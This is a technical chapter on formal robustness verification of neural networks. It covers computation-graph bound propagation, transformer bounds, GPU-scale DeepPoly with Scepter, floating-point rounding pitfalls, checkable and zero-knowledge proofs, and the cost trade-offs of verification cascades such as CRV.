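CROWN was designed for plain stacks of layers, but VNN-COMP includes residual networks and vision transformers. Verifiers can handle these mainly because of auto_LiRPA, a library that Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2020. α,β-CROWN uses it to compute bounds.

### From layer stacks to computation graphs

auto_LiRPA converts a network into a computation graph, in which each node is one operation and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. In a plain stack, every layer feeds only the layer after it. In a residual network, a layer's input also skips ahead and joins the result further on, so one node can feed several others.

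The backward pass on such a graph works as follows:

1. Start at the margin with a coefficient of 1.
2. Choose a node whose successors have all been processed, and add up the coefficients that they sent back to it.
3. Replace the node's output with a linear bound in terms of its own inputs. Send the resulting coefficients to those inputs and add the constant to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then minimise over the perturbation set.

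The order matters because the sign of a neuron's total coefficient determines which of its two lines to use. If one path contributes a coefficient of 1 and another contributes −1, the total is 0 and the neuron adds no relaxation error. Processing the paths separately would use the lower line for one and the upper line for the other, and the bound would include both errors.

Suppose the small network also had a skip connection that subtracts 2·x2 from the margin. Up to ε = 0.25, the hidden layer sends back coefficients of 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, and the skip connection sends back −2 for x2. The coefficients for each input sum to zero, so the bound is 1, which is exact. Bounding the two paths separately and adding the results would give 1 − 4ε.

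Supporting a new operation takes two rules, one for intervals and one for the backward step. The rest of the program stays the same, so it can bound many architectures.

### Products and softmax

Transformers, the networks behind language models, need rules for two operations that ordinary classifiers lack: multiplying two values that both depend on the input, and softmax. Their attention layers compute a score for each pair of positions in a text or image by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, which also depends on the input.

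CROWN's lower bound on a product pq came from the fact that (p − l_p)(q − l_q) cannot be negative. The upper bound comes from (p − l_p)(u_q − q) in the same way:

pq ≤ u_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·u_q.

The error of the lower bound is (p − l_p)(q − l_q), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, the lower bound is −p − q − 1. At p = q = 1, this bound is −3, while the true product is 1. Halving both ranges divides the largest error by four, so these bounds work well for small perturbations and get worse quickly as the perturbations grow.

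Softmax divides exp(s1) by the sum exp(s1) + exp(s2) + …, where s1, s2 and so on are the scores. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The tangent at a point d is exp(d)·(1 + s − d). If l is the lower bound on s, the tangent is positive over the whole range of s only when d is less than l + 1. Otherwise, the lower bound on the sum could be zero or negative, and the division would have no finite bound.

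The bounds on a softmax weight also depend on how the formula is written. If two scores s1 and s2 lie between −1 and 1, each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72. Dividing the interval for exp(s1) by the interval for exp(s1) + exp(s2) bounds the weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) gives the exact interval, 0.12 to 0.88, because each score now occurs only once.

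### What has been proved for transformers

Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues published the first verification method for transformers in 2020. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and let the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) of one or two words move within a given radius. They removed a division from the network's normalisation step to keep the bounds manageable. Their bounds were much tighter than IBP's, and each word's certified radius reflected how much it mattered to the sentiment.

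A radius around an embedding has no obvious meaning in language, since most points within it correspond to no word. Synonym substitution is easier to interpret, and the auto_LiRPA experiments covered it. Once CROWN has a linear lower bound, the worst substitution is easy to find. It uses the synonym that lowers the bound most at each position. If the attacker can replace only k words, the bound drops by the sum of the k largest reductions.

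In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which replaces CROWN's lines with zonotopes, shapes that record how neurons vary together. It handled transformers with up to 12 layers, and its certified radii were on average 28 times those of the earlier method. In 2024, Shi and colleagues extended branch and bound to products and other general operations, and tested it on small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 1/255.

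All of these networks classify short texts or small images. None of the results covers a large language model, where the errors from products and softmax would pass through many more and much wider attention layers.

### Networks with millions of neurons

The rules for the operations in convolutional networks are simple, but full CROWN runs a backward pass from every hidden neuron, and large image classifiers have millions of these neurons. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a program that speeds up these passes by doing part of the work in advance, once per architecture.

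Suppose two convolutions have a ReLU between them, and each of their neurons reads three neighbouring inputs. A backward pass from one output starts with three coefficients. The ReLU step rescales them, and the earlier convolution spreads them over five inputs. The weights and the perturbation set affect the coefficients' values but not their positions. General programs recompute the positions in every run, usually on the main processor while the graphics processor (GPU) sits idle. Scepter computes them in advance and produces a fixed list of GPU operations, which can be reused for other images, radii and weights.

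Some steps in a backward pass depend on the computed values. For example, an ordinary program may skip a coefficient that turns out to be zero. Scepter instead follows the network's connections and keeps the zeros, which doesn't change the bound.

On the 41 networks that both programs completed, Scepter ran DeepPoly, the analysis equivalent to full CROWN, 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on average. The advantage shrinks with size. It was 8.48 times on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons and only 1.95 times on those with 100,000 to a million. Above a million, auto_LiRPA did not complete DeepPoly at all. The table gives Scepter's running times on a GPU with 80 GB of memory:

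| Network | Neurons | Radius | IBP, seconds | CROWN-IBP, seconds | DeepPoly, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 million | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 45 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 2.94 million | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 190 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13.6 million | 0.000075 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 909 |

On ResNet50, DeepPoly takes about 1,200 times as long as CROWN-IBP because it also runs passes from hidden neurons, while CROWN-IBP runs a pass only from the output. auto_LiRPA completed the two methods that need less computation on both ResNet50 and VGG-16. Full backward passes for networks of this size now fit on one GPU.

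It is unclear whether the resulting bounds prove that any predictions cannot change. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" networks, while α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. But their tables list running times and memory use, without margins or a count of certified images. A run can finish with a negative lower bound on the margin, which does not certify the prediction.

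The running times suggest how many neurons IBP leaves unstable, because a variant called BoxPoly runs backward passes only for those neurons. On a ResNet18 trained with DiffAI, BoxPoly took 0.15 seconds and DeepPoly took 8.0, so IBP must have shown that nearly every neuron was stable. On a ResNet18 trained on adversarial examples, BoxPoly took 5.0 seconds and DeepPoly took 8.4, even though the radius was 25 times smaller. The ratios for ResNet50 (99 seconds against 190) and VGG-16 (509 against 909) are similar to this second case, so IBP probably leaves many neurons unstable on both networks. The running times don't show whether DeepPoly's final margins are positive.

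Even a successful proof would have limited value because the radii are so small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, one step in an 8-bit image is about 100 times the radius used for ResNet50 and 50 times the radius used for VGG-16, so the original would again be the only 8-bit image the proof covers.

Scepter's speed has a clearer benefit on small networks, where it lets branch and bound examine more cases. On 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, input splitting with Scepter proved all 80 within 19 seconds each. The same procedure with auto_LiRPA proved 12 within its 25-second limit. On another set of 36 control problems, the results were close, with 33 solved using Scepter and 32 using auto_LiRPA.

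### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Singh and colleagues prove that Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program, but the proof holds only in exact arithmetic, as do the soundness proofs for IBP and CROWN. Real networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation. The common formats are float64, float32, and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, which save memory and time but are less precise.

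Rounding can invalidate a correct proof even on the small network. At ε = 0.499756, just below the true limit of 0.5, splitting neuron 2 as in β-CROWN proves that the margin in exact arithmetic is at least 1 − 2ε, or about 0.0005. For the permitted input (0.999023, −0.499756), the exact scores are 1.499268 for the predicted class and 1.498779 for the competing class. But neighbouring float16 numbers near 1.5 are about 0.001 apart, so when the network runs in float16, both scores round to 1.499023 and the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties.

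Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such failures occur with real verifiers and image classifiers. They looked for images that a complete verifier could only just certify, where the perturbation set almost touched the decision boundary. Rounding was enough to put an adversarial image inside a set that the verifier had declared safe.

Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that mislead the verifier by exploiting floating-point rounding. Adding a small number to a very large one in floating point can lose the small number completely. In float16, for example, 2048 + 0.9 rounds to 2048, so subtracting 2048 again leaves 0 instead of 0.9. In their networks, such losses made the verifier's answer radically different from the network's true robustness. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible. For anyone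 who receives a network from an untrusted source, this is a more serious problem than an image that happens to lie near the decision boundary.

Both attacks targeted complete verifiers, whose answers leave no allowance for rounding error. An incomplete method usually underestimates the margin, and the underestimate can be large enough to cover the rounding error. This happens on the small network, where CROWN's bound at ε = 0.499756 is about −0.25, so CROWN does not produce the proof that float16 arithmetic would invalidate.

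Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this hope on a very conservative certifier, which multiplies one global Lipschitz constant by the radius. He and two colleagues had already formally verified the certifier's code. Murray still found certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified radius, on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Close to the decision boundary, the margin and the certified radius shrink towards zero, and the slack shrinks with them until it is smaller than the rounding error.

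In float32, the radii of these counterexamples were far too small to matter in practice. Counterexamples with meaningful radii were easier to find in float16 and bfloat16. Murray did not test IBP or CROWN, but both depend on the same assumption, and CROWN has no slack when every ReLU is stable.

### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy for rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. Processors can round in either direction, but the fastest matrix-multiplication libraries round to the nearest floating-point number, so a verifier that rounds outwards needs its own routines, which are usually slower. auto_LiRPA uses the ordinary round-to-nearest routines.

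A cheaper approach keeps ordinary rounding and widens the interval by the largest error it could have caused. Let u be the format's largest relative error in a single operation. For a sum of n products, the total error is at most γ times the sum of the products' absolute values, where γ = nu/(1 − nu). In IBP, the new radius at an affine layer then grows from |W|r to

|W|(r + γ|μ|) + γ|b|,

plus a similar allowance for rounding in the radius itself. This takes no extra matrix multiplication. The size of γ depends heavily on the format, as shown here for a layer with 1,024 inputs:

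| Format | u | γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | no bound, because nu exceeds 1 |

With inputs around 0.5, the float32 allowance adds less than 1% to a radius of 1/255, but it would add about 75% to the radius of 0.00004 used for ResNet50. In the 16-bit formats, the allowance is useless for a layer of this width. These are worst cases. In practice, rounding errors partly cancel, and many chips multiply in 16 bits but add in 32.

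Outward rounding makes the bounds valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results and so computes a slightly different function. If IBP performs the same additions and multiplications as the deployed network, in the same order and number format, its outward-rounded interval also contains the network's rounded output, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. But a GPU may add the terms in another order. The argument also fails for CROWN's bounds, because CROWN multiplies weight matrices together and the network never does. In 2025, Szász and colleagues distinguished between the exact and deployed networks, built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the operations, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

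Murray accounts for rounding error in his Lipschitz certifier by bounding how far the rounded network's outputs can differ from the exact network's. The margin must then exceed the effect of the perturbation plus this difference, and a separate test rules out numbers too large for the format. He finds that certification remains practical on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks but excludes sigmoid and tanh, because computing those functions introduces additional rounding error.

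### Results that others can check

Bugs in a verifier can produce false proofs, but linear bounds are easy to check independently. α-CROWN may need many gradient steps to find good slopes, but a checker only has to confirm that the slopes are valid and repeat the final bound calculation.

TorchLean does this in the proof assistant Lean. An outside program such as α,β-CROWN can supply the bounds, and TorchLean checks them against a formal definition of the network. George and colleagues also address errors that occur before the proof starts. Developers usually convert a network to another file format for the verifier, and the conversion can change, for example, how the network pads the edges of an image. The proof may then be correct, but for a different network. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network and to check the bounds.

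TorchLean's test examples include image robustness, controllers and tasks in the VNN-COMP format. A user still has to trust Lean's small core program and the statement of the property. TorchLean can also call fast GPU routines, but no proof in Lean guarantees that they compute what the definition specifies.

A checker of this kind needs the weights, which companies often keep secret. PANDA, a cryptographic system by Zhong and colleagues, removes this need with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that hides them but prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then runs CROWN privately and proves that each step was correct. Stating which case of the relaxation applies to a neuron would reveal something about its private bounds, so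 PANDA checks conditions that have the same form in every case.

The table gives average times on one processor core. As before, "4×[1024]" means three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and an output layer.

| Network | CROWN alone, seconds | Proving, seconds | Checking, seconds | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical queries, 2×[128], ReLU | 0.0001 | 23 | 0.8 | 3 MB |
| MNIST 3×[1024], ReLU | 0.22 | 102 | 4.6 | 9 MB |
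| MNIST 4×[1024], ReLU | 0.44 | 226 | 9.6 | 17 MB |
| MNIST 4×[1024], sigmoid | 0.47 | 327 | 14.1 | 31 MB |

The largest of these networks have 2.9 million parameters, and proving takes roughly 500 to 700 times as long as running CROWN. An earlier system, FairProof, lists the on/off patterns of the neurons, so its running time grows exponentially with network size, and it handled only networks with about 100 parameters.

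PANDA's guarantee has gaps. Its cryptography works with whole numbers, so the owner first rounds every value, to 14 bits in most of the tests. The proof covers this rounded calculation, not the original network. Zhong and colleagues tested only cases that CROWN had certified, and PANDA confirmed them all, so the tests don't show whether rounding could make a failed proof succeed. The network's architecture is public, and the tested code uses versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide everything. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would lengthen proving by a small constant factor. A customer also needs some assurance that the network in service is the one the owner committed to.

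In PANDA, both sides know the input, but a hospital checking a vendor's network on a patient's data may need to hide the input too. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, let the two parties compute the bound together, each holding numbers that look random on their own. Only the owner of the data learns the result. Choosing between CROWN's two lower slopes would complicate the joint calculation, so their system, SecureCROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which makes it a private version of Fast-Lin rather than of CROWN.

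SecureCROWN took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and relies on a trusted third party to distribute random numbers beforehand. It also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and it produces no proof that an outsider could check. A vendor that cheated during the calculation could therefore make a fragile network appear robust.

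## Which stage is enough to decide a case

IBP costs about as much as two forward passes, while branch and bound can run for hours. Many cases don't need the expensive methods, so a verifier can try the methods roughly in order of cost and stop at the first answer:

1. Search the perturbation set for an input that changes the prediction, for example with PGD.
2. Run IBP.
3. Run one CROWN pass back from the margin, using IBP's pre-activation bounds (CROWN-IBP).
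4. Run full CROWN, which computes tighter pre-activation bounds first.
5. Optimise the slopes, as α-CROWN does.
6. Split the case with branch and bound until every part has an answer or time runs out.

The attack can only disprove the claim, the four kinds of bound can only prove it, and branch and bound can do either. If time runs out, the case stays undecided. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a similar process in α,β-CROWN, which tries α-CROWN first and turns to branch and bound only when those bounds are too loose.

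The attack settles most cases in which the prediction can change. In the experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN's PGD attack found every counterexample before branch and bound began. Later stages can still find some counterexamples that an attack misses, because the verifier can run the network at the input where a linear bound is lowest. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) uses this check during branch and bound. In the small network at ε = 0.52, the bound with the best slope depends only on x2 and is lowest at x2 = −0.52. With x1 at its central value of 0.5, the true margin there is −0.02, so this input is a counterexample.

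### One proof is enough

Verification can safely stop at the first stage that finds a positive lower bound. Every stage's bound is sound, meaning the true minimum is at least that high, so a positive bound proves the property. For the small network at ε = 0.3, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.10 and CROWN gives 0.35. Both are valid, and CROWN's is enough to prove the property.

A stage's failure does not show whether the prediction can change. IBP, CROWN and the optimised slopes all give negative bounds at both ε = 0.48 and ε = 0.52, but the prediction is constant at 0.48 and can change at 0.52.

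A stage that takes more computation is not always stronger. On networks trained with IBP, CROWN can fail where IBP succeeds, so a verifier that skips IBP may miss some proofs. Different stages can also prove different margins. With ten classes, IBP might rule out seven of the nine other classes and CROWN the remaining two, which together prove that the prediction cannot change.

Stopping early is risky because it relies on every stage being correct. If a bug or rounding error makes one stage report a false proof, the procedure ends before a later stage can find the counterexample.

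### The small network at five radii

The next table lists the bounds for the small network. Because the network has only one hidden layer, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN give the same bounds and share a column.

| ε | IBP | CROWN | Optimised slopes | True minimum | What decides the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | IBP |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | CROWN-IBP |
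| 0.44 | −0.38 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.12 | optimised slopes |
| 0.48 | −0.46 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.04 | branch and bound, with one split |
| 0.52 | −0.54 | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.04 | attack |

The attack fails at the first four radii because no counterexample exists. At 0.52, PGD starting from the centre lowers x2 until it reaches (0.5, −0.52), where the margin is negative. It would find nothing from the bad starting corner described earlier, and the verifier would have to rely on a restart or on the lowest point of a later bound.

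### What predicts the stage

On this network, the radius alone determines which stage is enough. IBP is enough for radii below 0.25, CROWN below 0.417, optimised slopes below about 0.445, and branch and bound below 0.5.

The margin at the centre matters just as much. If the constant in the small network's margin were 2 instead of 1, every bound in the table would rise by 1. IBP's lowest bound would then be 0.46, so IBP would decide all five cases. Images that a network classifies by a wide margin therefore tend to need only the early stages.

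Depth and size have the opposite effect, loosening the bounds as errors build up from layer to layer. Le and colleagues computed DeepPoly bounds on the average pixel error of their image decoders. At the lowest noise level they tested, the bound was 0.10 for a decoder with four layers and 7,700 parameters, but above 1 for one with five layers and 143,400 parameters. A bound above 1 is useless when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

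How a network is trained can matter more than its size. When Le and colleagues retrained the larger decoder with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, the bound fell to 0.08. For classifiers, IBP is usually sufficient at large radii if the network was trained with IBP, but it is unlikely to prove anything about a deep network trained in the ordinary way.

The number of unstable neurons is the most direct predictor of which stage is enough, since only they need a relaxation. If IBP finds every neuron stable, the network is linear over the whole perturbation set, and one backward pass gives its exact minimum. No later stage is needed, even if the minimum is negative, because the pass also gives an input that attains it. Suppose the small network's margin were h1 − h2 + 0.3. At ε = 0.2 both neurons are stable, and IBP's bound is −0.5. The backward pass gives 0.3 + 2·x2, whose minimum is −0.1,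 and running the network at (0.5, −0.2) confirms a margin of −0.1.

With k unstable neurons, branch and bound needs at most 2ᵏ cases. The count is only a rough guide because splitting some unstable neurons, such as the small network's first neuron at ε = 0.48, does not improve the bound.

### The same economy inside one run

Full CROWN spends most of its time on backward passes from hidden neurons, and it can skip many of them. Luna, the bound propagator by LeCates and Wu, begins with an IBP pass through the whole network. It then takes each layer that feeds an activation function and decides how much more work to do:

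- If the layer is the first affine layer, IBP's bounds are already exact, so Luna keeps them.
- If IBP shows that every neuron in the layer is stable, Luna keeps IBP's bounds too.
- Otherwise Luna runs a backward pass, but only for the unstable neurons.

In the earlier example with an extra neuron, h3 = ReLU(m), Luna would not run a CROWN pass for h3 at ε = 0.2, because IBP already shows that h3 is stable. At ε = 0.3, IBP does not show that h3 is stable, so Luna would run a CROWN pass, which does show it.

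Keeping a loose range for a stable ReLU neuron doesn't loosen the final bound, because the neuron's relaxation is exact anyway. Luna also skips the pass when all the earlier operations are affine. The bounds remain sound, but they can be looser because IBP can lose cancellations across two consecutive affine layers. LeCates and Wu say that IBP is exact when all the earlier operations are affine, but that isn't true in general.

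How much this saves depends on how many neurons IBP leaves unstable. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, full CROWN runs backward passes for the 2,048 neurons in the second and third layers. If IBP leaves a tenth of them unstable, only about 205 still need a pass. If IBP leaves nearly all of them unstable, as it often does in deep networks with ordinary training, almost no passes are skipped. Scepter's BoxPoly variant, which skips the same kind of pass, saved far more time on the ResNet18 trained with DiffAI than on the one trained on adversarial examples.

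When Luna goes on to optimise slopes, it creates adjustable slopes only for the unstable neurons. A gradient step that improves the output bound can loosen the range of a hidden neuron, so Luna keeps and uses the tightest range found for each neuron at any step. This is safe, as is stopping early, because a sound bound stays valid even if a later calculation gives a looser one.

### How many cases each stage decides

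Few papers report how many cases each stage of a cascade decides, but the shares sometimes follow from other results. Gowal and colleagues tested their IBP-trained networks with PGD, with IBP and with an exact solver. Subtracting their error rates from one another gives the share for each method:

| Test set and radius | Misclassified or broken by PGD | Proved by IBP | Added by the exact solver | Remainder |
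| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 97.08% | 0.69% | 0.12% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12% | 91.79% | 0.16% | 1.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 44.12% | 5.90% | 4.89% |
| ImageNet (64-by-64), 1/255 | 90.88% | 6.13% | not run | 2.99% |

In the first three rows, the remainder includes both cases where only the solver found a counterexample and cases it left undecided. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues stopped after IBP because the solver was too slow for that network.

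The two methods that need the least computation decide about 98% of the MNIST images at a radius of 0.3 and 89% of the CIFAR-10 images. These conditions are favourable because training had made IBP's bounds tight.

Le and colleagues got a very different split on their largest decoder, even after the Lipschitz training. They tried to prove that the average pixel error stays below a threshold, for 50 combinations of image and noise level, seven thresholds and two descriptions of the input. Of these 700 claims, IBP proved none, while DeepPoly and α-CROWN proved the same 211. The other 489 stayed undecided, and some may be false.

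### Cascading Robustness Verification

A cascade can also combine verifiers from outside the CROWN family. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, February 2026) describes a system called CRV. It first runs LP-cert, Wong and Kolter's bound, and sends only the images that LP-cert fails to verify to SDP-cert, a semidefinite programme.

They tested CRV on two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The first, Grad-NN, was trained with a penalty based on semidefinite programming, and the second, LP-NN, with Wong and Kolter's method. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1, with running times in minutes per image on a six-core processor.

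| Method | Grad-NN: proved | Grad-NN: minutes | LP-NN: proved | LP-NN: minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LP-cert | 42% | omitted | 82% | omitted |
| SDP-cert | 88% | 329.0 | 88% | 329.0 |
| CRV | 88% | 190.8 | 88% | 59.2 |
| CRV with fast stepwise relaxation | 88% | 111.3 | 88% | 34.6 |

The method in the last row also divides SDP-cert into steps. It starts with only some of the constraints, adds more for the remaining images, and leaves out any that barely improve the bound. On LP-NN it takes 89.5% less time than SDP-cert. The largest reduction at any radius is 89.6%, which is reported as "up to ~90%".

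This saves time only for someone who would otherwise run SDP-cert on every image. The fastest version still takes over half an hour per image, and the tests include neither IBP nor CROWN. In the 2018 experiments, CROWN took 0.17 seconds to find a certified radius against one rival class on a network with a hidden layer twice as wide.

The running times also appear to be calculated rather than measured. LP-cert leaves 58% of the images unproven on Grad-NN, and 58% of 329.0 minutes is 190.8. It leaves 18% unproven on LP-NN, and 18% of 329.0 is 59.2. All 24 cascade times in the paper fit this pattern. Maleki and Adibi leave out LP-cert's time because it is far shorter, so plain CRV's saving equals the share of images that LP-cert proves. The calculation assumes that SDP-cert takes as long on each remaining image as it does on the average image.

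The difference between the networks is good evidence that how a network is trained predicts which stage is enough to decide a case. The networks have the same architecture, and SDP-cert proves the same share of images on each, but LP-cert proves nearly twice as many images on the network trained for it.

CRV can also prove more than either of its parts. On Grad-NN at ε = 0.25, LP-cert proved 14% of the images, SDP-cert 22% and CRV 36%. The first two shares add up to exactly the third, so no image was proved by both LP-cert and SDP-cert. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on some images. The sample was small, however, since every percentage in the results is even, which suggests 50 images, and the 14% would then be seven images.

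CRV has no attack stage, but it could probably save time by adding one. At ε = 0.1, PGD changed LP-NN's prediction on 12% of the images. These images cannot be proved robust, so they are among the 18% that go to SDP-cert. Running PGD first would leave only 6% for SDP-cert and could cut CRV's remaining time by up to two thirds. The actual reduction would be smaller, because SDP-cert stops at the first rival class it cannot rule out and so takes less time on these images.

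CORE, a later system by some of the same researchers, handles each rival class separately (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*). For each rival, it moves to a tighter verifier only if those that need less computation fail, and it stops trying to certify the image if the last verifier also fails. The paper also introduces a relaxation that links selected pairs of neurons and needs an intermediate amount of computation.

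Rerunning a verifier only for the rival classes it has not ruled out saves time. For an image of an eight in the CRV paper, a loose version of SDP-cert ruled out eight of the nine rivals, all but "two". CRV would rerun SDP-cert on all nine, which took 338 minutes, whereas rerunning it only for "two" takes 42 minutes. On a fully connected MNIST network, Maleki and colleagues report that CORE verified as many images as SDP-cert in up to 86.3% less time.

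### When a stage pays for itself

The expected time per case for a cascade is

t1 + (1 − D1)·t2 + (1 − D2)·t3 + …

Here t1, t2 and so on are the average times of the stages, and D1, D2 and so on are the shares of cases decided by the end of each stage. If an extra stage takes time t per case and decides a share p of the cases that reach it, it saves an average of p·R per case, where R is the average time the later stages would have spent on each case it decides. The extra stage is worth running only if p·R is greater than t.

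When the next stage is much slower, a stage needs to decide only a small share of cases to save time. On ResNet50, DeepPoly took about 1,200 times as long as CROWN-IBP, so running CROWN-IBP first saves time if it decides more than about one case in 1,200.

In the stepwise version of SDP-cert, by contrast, the loosest step took more time than it saved. On Grad-NN at ε = 0.1, it took 103.6 minutes per image and proved 42% of the images. Those images could then skip the middle step, which took 152.4 minutes, for an average saving of 0.42 × 152.4 = 64.0 minutes per image. The middle step alone would have proved the same 88% as the full SDP-cert, in 152.4 minutes instead of an average of 192.0 for both steps. At ε = 0.15 and above, the loosest step proved nothing. At ε = 0.25, all three steps together took 205.8 minutes, while running SDP-cert directly took 155.9. This is a 32% slowdown, which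 one of Maleki and Adibi's tables lists as a speedup.

A fast stage is also redundant if the next stage starts with the same calculation. In the tests by Le and colleagues, DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per proof and α-CROWN about 0.11, because α-CROWN's first pass is equivalent to DeepPoly and it stops as soon as a bound is good enough. Running DeepPoly separately first would save almost no time. Running IBP before CROWN-IBP, however, adds no computation, because CROWN-IBP uses IBP's pre-activation bounds anyway.

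The order of the stages also affects the time. Gowal and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts, or about 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, while IBP takes the equivalent of about two. On their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, running IBP first leaves only 8.21% of the images for the attack, which reduces the average from up to 4,000 passes per image to about 330. Even if IBP proved nothing, running it first would add only about two passes to the 4,000. Running IBP before a long attack therefore makes sense, even though verifiers commonly attack first.

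None of this reduces the time spent on cases that no stage can decide. In Konstantin Kaulen's runs of α,β-CROWN, about 5% of the tasks reached the limit of 1,000 seconds, which adds about 50 seconds to the average time per task. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists 411 proofs that needed branch and bound, which took about 23 seconds each on average with a standard splitting rule. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) sets a limit of 1,800 seconds but stops earlier on cases that look likely to time out, which can miss a proof but cannot produce a false one.
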